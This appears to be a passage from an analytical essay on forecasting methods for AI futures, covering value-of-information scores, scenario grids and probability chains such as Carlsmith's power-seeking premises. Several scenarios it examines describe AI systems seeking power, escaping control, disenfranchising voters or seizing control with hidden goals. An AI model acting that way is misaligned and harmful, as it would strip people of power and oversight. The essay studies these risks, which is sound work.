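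A vague dimension becomes observable only when someone picks thresholds. For the event in which AI systems shut people out, McCaslin and colleagues listed several thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough. One is that AI systems in some country stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another is that they freeze assets belonging to at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year. Anyone could check in 2030 whether these thresholds had been met. But like other questions about events, they could miss gradual disempowerment.

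The criterion scenario writers most easily neglect is that a dimension should respond to action. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds without focusing on what a government would need to be able to do in them. It adds that exploring such worlds may be a necessary first step.

"Responds to action" can mean that people can change the state of a dimension, or that the best thing to do depends on that state. Rain fits only the second meaning. *Value of Imperfect Information*, a university lecture (Doss-Gollin, 2026), gives an example with a 30 percent chance of rain, where carrying an umbrella costs $5 and getting caught without one costs $50. Without a forecast, it's best to carry the umbrella for $5. Someone with a perfect forecast would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost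 of 0.3 × $5 = $1.50, so the forecast is worth $3.50. Whether AI systems have experiences also fits only the second meaning. People can't decide the answer, but it affects how they ought to treat those systems.

### Value of information

Forecasters often can't put a dollar value on what they would do with the answer to a question, so McCaslin and colleagues measure how much the answer would change the forecasters' beliefs. This measure, which they call the *value of information* (VOI), combines importance and uncertainty in one number.

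Let U be the outcome that matters, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and let c be an event that people will be able to observe sooner. A forecaster estimates P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). Suppose these are 10, 20 and 30 percent. The probability of U if c doesn't happen then follows, because the two cases have to average out to the original 10 percent:

P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c)) = (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.80 = 5 percent.

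The next step is to measure the size of each shift, from 10 percent up to 30 and from 10 percent down to 5. The study uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome, an old forecast p and a new forecast q, it is

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average number of points a forecaster gains by updating, under a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who moves from 10 to 30 percent gains 1.58 points if U happens and loses 0.36 if it doesn't. The average gain, weighted by the new forecast's probabilities, is 0.3 × 1.58 − 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.222. The same calculation for the move down to 5 percent gives 0.024.

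The VOI is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U)) = 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064.

There is a decision for which the value of information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new beliefs. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that there is none for which it equals the plain distance between them, meaning the number of percentage points the forecast moves.

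A VOI of 0.064 means little without a maximum to compare it with. The most useful thing anyone could learn is the answer to U itself, which is worth the *entropy* of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

maximum VOI = P(U) × log(1/P(U)) + (1 − P(U)) × log(1/(1 − P(U))).

At 10 percent the maximum is 0.469, so the event c scores 0.064 / 0.469, or about 14 percent of the maximum. Learning whether c happens would remove about a seventh of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. Scaling also makes it possible to compare people who start from very different forecasts. The two groups in the study put extinction at roughly 17 percent and 0.25 percent on average, and the maximum at 17 percent is about 26 times the maximum at 0.25 percent.

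The table compares this event with two others, all for a forecaster who starts at 10 percent.

| Event | Chance it happens | Forecast of U if it does | Forecast of U if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely, large effect | 20% | 30% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Very unlikely, nearly decisive | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Even odds, small effect | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

An impact-uncertainty matrix with two or three levels could easily rank the first two events equally. It also couldn't show that the third event, though as uncertain as an event can be, is worth only about a twentieth as much as the first.

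### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts would produce questions with a higher value of information (VOI) than the popular ones on forecasting websites. The outcome they wanted to predict was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-term predictions) for about an hour each.

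Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that they thought were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a lot. For events further down the tree, they could estimate the likelihood assuming that earlier events had happened. The researchers offered a $1,000 prize for the best questions. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions, adjusting thresholds that would have made a "yes" almost certain or almost impossible.

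Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team shortened the list using these quick scores and those of colleagues who stood in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. The study had full scores for 13 interview questions and ten popular questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .025). Among questions with later answers, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

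The scores were low. The best question, about AI killing more than a million people, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, followed by one about AI systems shutting people out, at 3.6 percent. Learning the answer to the best question would therefore still leave a forecaster with about 94 percent of their uncertainty about extinction, on average. The best popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28 percent.

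The worried experts scored some questions higher than the superforecasters did. They gave 14.7 percent of the maximum to the question of whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, while superforecasters gave it 0.4 percent. The two groups also disagreed about several other questions.

### How much weight the results can bear

For each of the two leading questions, a single respondent produced much of the score. One superforecaster put the chance of AI systems shutting people out at 0.5 percent, but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum for this person, because half of their total probability of extinction came from scenarios in which AI systems shut people out. The other seven superforecasters average about 0.5 percent of the maximum on the same question. With that lower score, the interview questions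 due by 2030 would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones. The general result therefore doesn't depend on this person, but the ranking of individual questions does. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had selected most of them for high VOI, based partly on the judgements of the same eight superforecasters who later scored them, but had picked the website questions for popularity. McCaslin and colleagues say it's unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions finds more of them. The selection was also unreliable. The researchers had kept one question, about companies letting AI buy goods on its own, at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts ranked it second among the questions due by 2030.

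More fundamentally, VOI measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions up to two years ahead. There is little evidence on whether people are good at conditional forecasts, and the superforecasters often broke the rules of probability at first. For example, someone who thinks an event is 40 percent likely and would make extinction 30 percent likely can't put the overall chance of extinction at 10 percent, because 40 percent of 30 percent is already 12 percent.

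After 2030, the researchers can directly test whether forecasters update as they predicted. The researchers put some of the questions on public platforms for more people to forecast. Judging by their titles, the Forecasting Research Institute's later forum posts, up to October 2025, include a check on the near-term accuracy of an earlier tournament but no repeat of the interviews.

Later work has focused on reducing the effort the method requires. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where half the participants wrote intermediate questions and the other half scored them with a version of VOI. On average, the judges found questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, more informative than those written by people. The contest was very small, but if the result holds up, judging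 the questions would take more work than writing them.

### Where the criteria conflict

Important questions tend to be hard to answer. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), experts rated possible research questions for importance and feasibility. "What are the most probable AI development scenarios?" averaged 4.11 for importance but only 2.86 for feasibility. The question of why progress is faster on some measures than others averaged 3.40 for importance and 3.56 for feasibility.

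The same conflict appears in the interview study. The experts' scores for questions due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9 percent of the maximum, against 0.6 percent for questions due by 2030. Forecasters can learn more from an event close to the outcome, but they have to wait decades to see whether it happens. The extreme case is an event that is part of the outcome. Molly therefore bans questions whose conditions overlap with those of U, because the overlap alone would give them high scores.

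An informative dimension might still be useless as a target for action, because preventing a warning event might do nothing about the danger it reveals. Experts in the study thought extinction was about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out by 2030. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a warning could frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not expect this particular harm to provoke much of a response. In a separate study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group thought that escalating disasters would lower the risk. A conditional probability combines what an event reveals about the world with what the event causes, and the interviewers did not ask people to separate the two.

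The hardest conflict is between importance and independence. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and humans lose control in 30 percent of fast futures and 10 percent of slow ones. Learning whether progress is fast would then provide 6.5 percent of the maximum VOI for a forecast of whether humans keep control, slightly more than the best question in the superforecasters' survey. If humans lost control in 20 percent of futures at either speed, speed and control would be independent and the VOI would be zero. The VOI of one dimension for another therefore also measures how far the two are from being independent. A dimension that matters because it shapes who holds power, whose values count and whether anyone can change course can't be independent of those dimensions.

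A researcher can drop the important dimension to keep the set tidy, or keep it and estimate the others conditional on it. McCaslin and colleagues took the second approach with their four events, which required 15 probabilities for the scenarios and 16 more for the chance of extinction in each. They thought this was too much work to ask of the experts, so only superforecasters did it.

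## Building scenarios from axes and grids

After choosing their dimensions, researchers must turn them into a handful of scenarios that other people can use. In the simplest method, they cross two dimensions and write scenarios for different parts of the resulting map. In the most thorough, they list every combination of values across many dimensions, remove the contradictory ones and choose scenarios from the rest.

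### Two axes

A two-axis map has one dimension running across the page and another running up it, so readers can take it in at a glance. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a 2025 study from a Brussels think tank, sorts its futures this way. One axis is the pace of progress. At the fast end, AI automates research on AI, which quickly leads to autonomous systems that can do almost any task. At the gradual end, progress levels off and developers settle for narrower tools. The other axis is centralisation, meaning whether one dominant actor develops the most advanced AI or many competitors do. The study tells five stories, each with two endings:

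| Story | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Developers run short of good training data and progress stalls | Cheap, open AI becomes an everyday tool | Open models set off a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable AI agents | Digital workers drive growth but workers lose out | Governments can no longer challenge the companies |
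| Diplomacy | After a major AI incident, the great powers slow down | AI advances on a steady, controlled path | Competition starts up again |
| Arms Race | The US and China back rival national efforts | China invades Taiwan | A long rivalry between several powers |
| Take-off | AI systems speed up their own development | People prosper in a world that AI largely runs | AI systems with hidden goals seize control |

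Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) admit in *Advanced AI*, which contains the stories in full, that the two axes are "not precisely defined" and that each story's position is approximate. In Big AI, for example, a handful of American firms run the AI economy. That falls between one dominant actor and open competition among many, so two careful readers could put the story at opposite ends of the axis. The pace axis is also imprecise, because its two ends differ both in how fast AI improves and in what kind of AI results. The researchers put numbers on the stories. For example, the largest training run starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. But they chose these rates to suit the stories, so the rates can't be used to decide where a story belongs on the axes.

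A story's position on the two axes also does not determine its outcome. The two endings of Take-off share the same history until 2030, and from 2029 onwards the study gives both the same score for how far AI has automated AI research. They differ in whether the AI systems' goals match people's, which neither axis measures.

Other maps use outcomes as their axes. Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 ways that humans and AI might coexist according to how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. It notes that humans give up control in most of the 26. That count depends on which scenarios the map includes, so it doesn't measure how likely humans are to lose control. If the map had included ten versions of a future in which humans stay in charge, humans might have kept control in most of its scenarios.

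### Scores on six axes

Scoring scenarios on more axes makes it easier to see how they differ. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six axes. It updates the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office first prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

For that earlier set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and picked five uncertainties that seemed important and hard to predict. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

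In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept these uncertainties with small changes. The main change was to split one axis in two, which made six axes in total, after reviewers objected that it mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. The table gives the scores for the four scenarios in which AI progress slows or continues at its present rate.

| Axis, from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
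|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: progress slows → accelerates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution: a few leading developers → many | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Security: AI often escapes control → stays under control | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption: AI has limited autonomy → runs much of the economy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement: AI mostly helps workers → mostly replaces them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation: rivalry and conflict → shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

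In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, progress accelerates until AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. Many people lose their jobs, a few American developers control the technology, and both security and cooperation are weak.

Scores like these let a reader compare scenarios one difference at a time. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. This brings down prices and frees countries from dependence on the US, but it also arms criminals, so the security score falls from 4 to 2. A map of pace and centralisation would show that the two scenarios differ in who has the technology, but not that Open Frontier is much more dangerous.

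Some of the six axes still combine several dimensions. The security axis, for example, covers both whether AI systems obey their operators and whether criminals can misuse them. Transformation Economy scores 4 because its systems generally act as intended, even though serious misuse continues. A scenario in which AI always obeyed its operators and criminals used it freely would be hard to score.

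The ends of the scale also depend on what the office considered plausible when it set them. Even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. In Take-Off, the office's fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything from 2029. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies about an even chance that AI will advance faster than that.

Officials use the scenarios to test policies, so the Government Office for Science left out any action by the British government and deliberately avoided largely benign futures. None of the five scenarios in the earlier set scored above 3 for global cooperation. The 2026 edition added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. Neither edition estimates how likely the scenarios are, so the earlier set's scores are not evidence that cooperation is improbable.

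### The full grid

In *general morphological analysis*, the analyst lists the dimensions, gives each a few possible states (often called *conditions*), and treats every combination of one state per dimension as a candidate scenario. The analyst then does a *cross-consistency assessment*, going through the states two at a time to check whether both could be true in the same world. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and Tom Ritchey, a Swedish researcher, later adapted it to policy problems that are hard to quantify.

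For example, a grid for the year 2050 could have three dimensions. AI stays below human level, matches people or surpasses them. Either humans or AI systems make the most important decisions. Either most adults have paid jobs or few do. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios. The assessment of how AI's abilities fit with the other two dimensions might look like this:

| | Humans decide | AI systems decide | Most adults have jobs | Few adults have jobs |
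|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays below human level | possible | no | possible | no |
| AI matches people | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| AI surpasses people | possible | possible | possible | possible |

The other four pairs, which combine who decides with who has a job, all seem possible. A "no" for any pair rules out every scenario that contains it. That removes three of the four scenarios with weak AI and leaves nine of the original twelve.

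In a grid this small, checking pairs is no quicker than reading the scenarios, since there are 16 pairs and only 12 scenarios. It saves a lot of work in larger grids. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, built one of the largest grids of AI futures, with 14 dimensions. Four of these have four conditions and ten have three, which makes 46 conditions in their table, although their text gives 47. The number of scenarios is

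4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544.

To count the pairs, take all 46 × 46 ordered pairs, subtract those within a single dimension, and halve the result, because the order doesn't matter:

(46² − 4 × 4² − 10 × 3²) / 2 = (2,116 − 154) / 2 = 981.

At one minute each, going through all the pairs would take about 16 hours, and all the scenarios nearly 29 years of nonstop work. Adding another dimension with three conditions would triple the number of scenarios but add only 3 × 46 = 138 pairs.

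How much of the grid survives depends on how strict the checker is. Every scenario in this grid contains 91 pairs, one for each way of choosing two of the 14 dimensions, and the scenario is removed if the checker rules out any of them. If a checker ruled out 1 percent of the pairs at random, about 6 million scenarios would survive on average. If the checker ruled out 10 percent, only about 1,000 would. Two experts who disagreed about fewer than a tenth of the pairs could therefore end up with very different sets of possible futures.

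### Conflicts that pairs don't reveal

Three conditions can be impossible together even though any two of them are compatible. The Centre for Future Generations found a case like this while building the five stories on its two-axis map, which came from a grid of nine yes-or-no questions. It involves three statements:

- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
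- There is no binding international agreement on AI safety.

Any two of these can be true together. Without an agreement, an American company could be far ahead, or American and Chinese companies could be close together. With an agreement, an international consortium could be far ahead while American and Chinese companies are close together. But the researchers judged that all three can't be true at once, because without an agreement the front-runner would be a national company, and an American company with a clear lead would be more than a year ahead of its Chinese rivals. They found this conflict because they checked some groups of three as well as pairs.

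Even this rule has a gap, because ruling out the combination also rules out a clear Chinese lead without an agreement. If a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead, all three statements would be true, since an American company that trails its Chinese rival is also less than a year ahead of it.

Checking every group of three conditions takes far more work than checking pairs. Kilian and colleagues' grid has 12,856 groups of three, which would take more than five working weeks to check at a minute each. This could still miss conflicts that arise only among four or more conditions.

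### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate questions and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and least dependent on each other. It dropped job loss because it saw this as largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes. The British government, which has to plan for unemployment, gave job loss its own axis.

Nine yes-or-no questions make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Besides the three-way conflict, the researchers describe three rules for removing some of them. They dropped futures with an escalating US–China race but no automation of AI research, since they thought governments would not see AI as a security priority without it. They also dropped futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals, since misalignment matters less when AI is weaker. Finally, they dropped futures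 in which powerful open models exist but cause no large-scale misuse.

The two rules about automated research together remove three in every eight combinations, the rule about open models removes one in four, and the three-way conflict removes one in eight. These rules act on separate sets of questions, so together they leave

512 × 5/8 × 3/4 × 7/8 = 210 combinations.

The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main stories and revised them, some considerably, with help from 20 outside experts. The team had first assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so the team gave the Arms Race story both endings.

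Some of the rules exist for reasons other than consistency. The researchers say they left out harmless open models because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because a future without misuse is unlikely. The alignment rule is also odd, because a world where AI never automates research and nobody has solved alignment sounds a lot like the study's own Plateau. Presumably the researchers stopped tracking alignment in futures where AI was weak. A scenario's absence from the final ten is therefore not evidence that it is improbable.

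### Kilian's survey

Kilian and colleagues wanted to shape the scenarios with experts' ratings rather than a small team's judgement. They surveyed people at universities, AI companies and organisations that study existential risk, along with members of online forums about AI alignment. Respondents rated each condition separately for how likely it was and how much it would affect society and security. The researchers received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found hard to judge. They acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

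Respondents gave the highest impact score, 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or less. They scored its likelihood at only 0.45. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, and AI systems that seek power scored 0.84 and 0.65. Respondents thought leading companies in several countries were more likely to develop advanced AI (0.66) than a single lab or government programme was (0.38). They also thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years (0.66) than within 20 years (0.42), which looks dated now that some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

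To get from ratings to scenarios, the researchers paired the conditions and averaged the two sets of scores for each pair. They then used a standard algorithm, *k-means clustering*, to sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores, which they developed into four futures:

| Future | Kind of AI | World around it | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Little better than in 2022, and widely available | Countries turn inward | After about 2062 |
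| Accelerating Change | Powerful, developed by competing companies | Corporations grow more powerful than states | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many simpler systems that interact and adapt | Monopolies, and systems that are hard to control | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | One system that suddenly becomes superintelligent | An arms race, with a non-Western country in the lead | Before about 2042 |

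The averaging step is a mistake if the likelihoods are probabilities. Human-level AI scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the researchers gave the combination 0.53. But a combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, so this one can't be more than 51 percent likely. If the two were independent, it would be about 28 percent likely. The probabilities of the three possible arrival times should also add up to 100 percent, since advanced AI can arrive only once, but their scores add up to 151 percent. The scores make more sense as ratings of how plausible each condition seemed.

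The consistency check also seems to have done very little. Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after removing inconsistent ones, but the grid contains only 981. Their survey also had three separate scenarios about superintelligence, and counting these as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 possible pairs, one fewer than they report. This suggests the check mostly removed pairs within the same dimension, which no scenario could contain anyway.

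The clustering is a more basic problem because it groups conditions that received similar ratings, whether or not they would occur together. The arrival of advanced AI more than 40 years from now scored 0.34 for impact and 0.43 for likelihood. The condition that today's safety techniques will work on much more advanced systems scored 0.34 and 0.42. The algorithm therefore treats the two as nearly identical, though neither makes the other any more likely. The researchers never asked respondents how likely one condition would be given another. The four futures are therefore better treated as stories the researchers wrote with the help of a survey than as survey results. The ratings of single conditions are still useful as a record of what a group of experts thought in 2022.

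### Detail makes a scenario less likely

A scenario comes true only if all of its details do, so each detail a writer adds makes it less probable. Yet added detail tends to make a scenario seem more probable to readers, because a story with causes and characters is easier to imagine than a bare claim. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* for the error of rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts. Kilian and colleagues built the same error into a formula by averaging the likelihoods of two conditions.

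*Loss of Control*, one of the two endings of the Centre for Future Generations' *Take-off*, describes its scenario in detail. In early 2032, drones the size of birds kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AI systems responsible have conflicting goals, so they negotiate and build a joint successor called Descendent. By 2196, the 220 million people still alive live in comfortable enclaves that they are not allowed to leave.

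Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems take control from humans. If they do, the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that many systems with different goals are involved. If so, there is a 50 percent chance that they agree on a successor instead of fighting, and if they agree, a 30 percent chance that they spare some people. The story so far has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 percent, and adding the drones, the dates or the enclaves would lower it further. More than 90 percent of the probability the forecaster gives to AI systems taking control lies in other stories, which someone who pictures only this one may overlook.

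The same objection applies to *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company almost month by month as its AI systems take over AI research, and then splits into two endings. In one, the systems wipe out humanity. In the other, the US slows down in time and a small group of people ends up in control of extremely powerful AI. The chance that events would follow either version closely was always tiny. But the broader claim that AI could automate AI research within a few years can still be true even if every other detail is wrong. The forecasters now state that claim separately, with probabilities, so people can judge it without the story.

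### Preparing for futures without predicting them

The usual defence of scenarios is that they help people prepare. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions, and the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of artificial general intelligence with military planning, in which planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11 even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be serious. The RAND researchers also warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue that preparing for harder ones often produces tools that work in easier ones too.

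This answer works well when a scenario reveals a weakness in a plan. For example, a government might intend to support people who lose their jobs to AI by taxing AI profits. In the Transformation Economy scenario, most of those profits go abroad and tax revenue from wages falls. Officials can see that the plan might fail without knowing how likely the scenario is. The scenario's details make it useful here, since a bare statement that "AI displaces many workers" would not have raised the question of where the profits go.

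But governments have limited budgets, and how much they should spend on a precaution depends at least roughly on how likely the danger is. Refusing to give probabilities leaves readers to guess them, and they may well give more weight to the most vivid scenario.

A plan that works in every published scenario can still fail in one that nobody wrote up. Six axes with five points each make 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles, and the Government Office for Science describes five. It acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI is more widely adopted, although law, cost or distrust could keep very capable AI out of use. A health service that planned to rely on very capable AI for diagnosis would do well in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare, but AI is less capable there, so the planners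 might not expect patients to refuse much better systems too. Users can reduce this risk by changing one score at a time and checking whether the plan still works.

### What a 2030 scenario leaves open

Most of these scenarios stop before it is clear where the world ends up. The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each of its scenarios and warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. In Slow Burn, AI might have only a modest lasting effect on the economy, like computers in the 1990s, or institutions might be unprepared for a later breakthrough. In Augmented Growth, humans still take part in most decisions in 2030, but the laws and customs that keep them involved may not last. In Transformation Economy, humans overrule AI less and less often, which could be the start of gradual disempowerment. All three scenarios leave open whether humans keep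 control, how widely they share power and whether people can later change course.

Nine of the ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations are also short-term. Even *The Cognitive Revolution*, the happier ending of Take-off, closes in 2032, when humanity decides to slow down and think about what kind of future is worth pursuing. That decision could lead to nearly any of the long-run outcomes in the literature.

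A forecaster can still use routes to estimate long-run outcomes, by asking how likely each route is and how likely the outcome would be if the world took it. The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or accelerated by 2030. Suppose the chances of these are 10, 30 and 60 percent, and the chances that humans keep control in the long run are 90, 85 and 70 percent respectively. The overall chance of keeping control is then

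0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 76.5 percent.

This sum works because the three kinds of progress are mutually exclusive and cover every case. It would not work for the five scenarios, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several of them.

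## Chains of conditional probabilities

To estimate the probability of a particular route to disaster, forecasters list the events that would all have to happen, estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. This method follows from the *chain rule* of probability, which also gave the chance of the best scenario in the toy example about control, shared power and revision.

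Counting possible futures shows why multiplying conditional probabilities works. If 500 of 1,000 possible futures contain event A, and 60 percent of those 500 also contain event B, then 300 contain both. If half of those 300 contain event C, then 150 of the 1,000 contain all three, which equals 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5. The estimate for B has to be its share among the futures that contain A. If only 50 of the other 500 futures contain B, its chance across all 1,000 is 35 percent, and a forecaster who used that figure would get 175 futures with both A and B instead of 300.

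The rule is exact, so people who argue about chains disagree about whether anyone can supply the conditional estimates and whether every event on the list is necessary for the outcome.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain in Carlsmith's 2021 report concerns "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

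| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
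| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith holds back 20 percent on premise 2 mostly because collections of specialised tools, none of which plans for itself, might be able to do the work people want done. Premise 3 gets only 40 percent because a system with imperfect goals is still safe if it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets, and because Carlsmith expects testing to reveal many problems before release. Premise 4 is more likely than not because, if the first three hold, people are building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. Carlsmith doesn't rate it higher partly because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. Premise 5 drops back to 40 percent because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane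 Katrina, is far less than the end of human power.

Small changes in the probabilities of the steps produce large changes in their product. With low-end estimates for all the premises, Carlsmith's product fell to 1 percent or less, and with high-end ones it rose to about 40 percent. The six central estimates have the same product as 61 percent at every step, while 86 percent at every step would give 40 percent overall. Carlsmith's overall central estimate also moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

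In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10 percent but kept the 2021 numbers for the premises. Greater confidence that powerful AI is coming can't fully explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain and the other four stayed the same, the product would be 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9 percent. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes that the premises don't cover.

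### What has happened to the premises since

Events up to December 2026 bear mostly on the first two premises. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Premise 1 requires AI to do this only for some tasks that confer power, and by 2070, so Carlsmith's 65 percent now looks much too low. Premise 2 also looks stronger. In 2021 it was reasonable to wonder whether anyone would need AI that plans, but companies now compete to sell AI agents that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives the 9.9 percent calculated above.

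The remaining premises are mostly about how people and much more capable systems will behave, so recent progress is less direct evidence about them. No AI system has come close to causing $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. But the likelihood of these premises does depend on when powerful AI arrives. One reason Carlsmith gave for doubting premise 3 was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s, there would be only a few years.

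An estimate conditional on "APS systems are possible by 2070" averages over early and late arrivals. For example, a forecaster might give premise 3 a 55 percent chance if the systems arrive early and 30 percent if they arrive late. If early arrival has a 40 percent chance, the average is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40 percent, which is Carlsmith's number. On learning that arrival will be early, the forecaster should switch to 55 percent. With the first two premises certain, the product of the probabilities is 13.6 percent. The probabilities of premises 4 and 5 might also need to rise, since fast progress leaves less time to respond to warnings.

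### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much longer chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose panellists put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. They define transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they require it to be in large-scale use by 2043. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement from December 2026.

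| Event, by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Too low |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Too low |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Too low |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Probably too low |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Open |
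| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Open |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | Too low if AGI comes early |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Too low if AGI comes early |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | Too low if AGI comes early |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.4 percent. The two software steps multiply to 24 percent, the three hardware and robot steps to 4.4 percent, and the five steps about avoiding derailment to 38 percent.

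The estimates for the software steps have held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought learning would be slow because many human skills take years of practice, in which each attempt builds on feedback from the last. But if the AI Futures Project's forecast is roughly right, the chance that both steps will be complete before 2028 is higher than the 24 percent Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2043.

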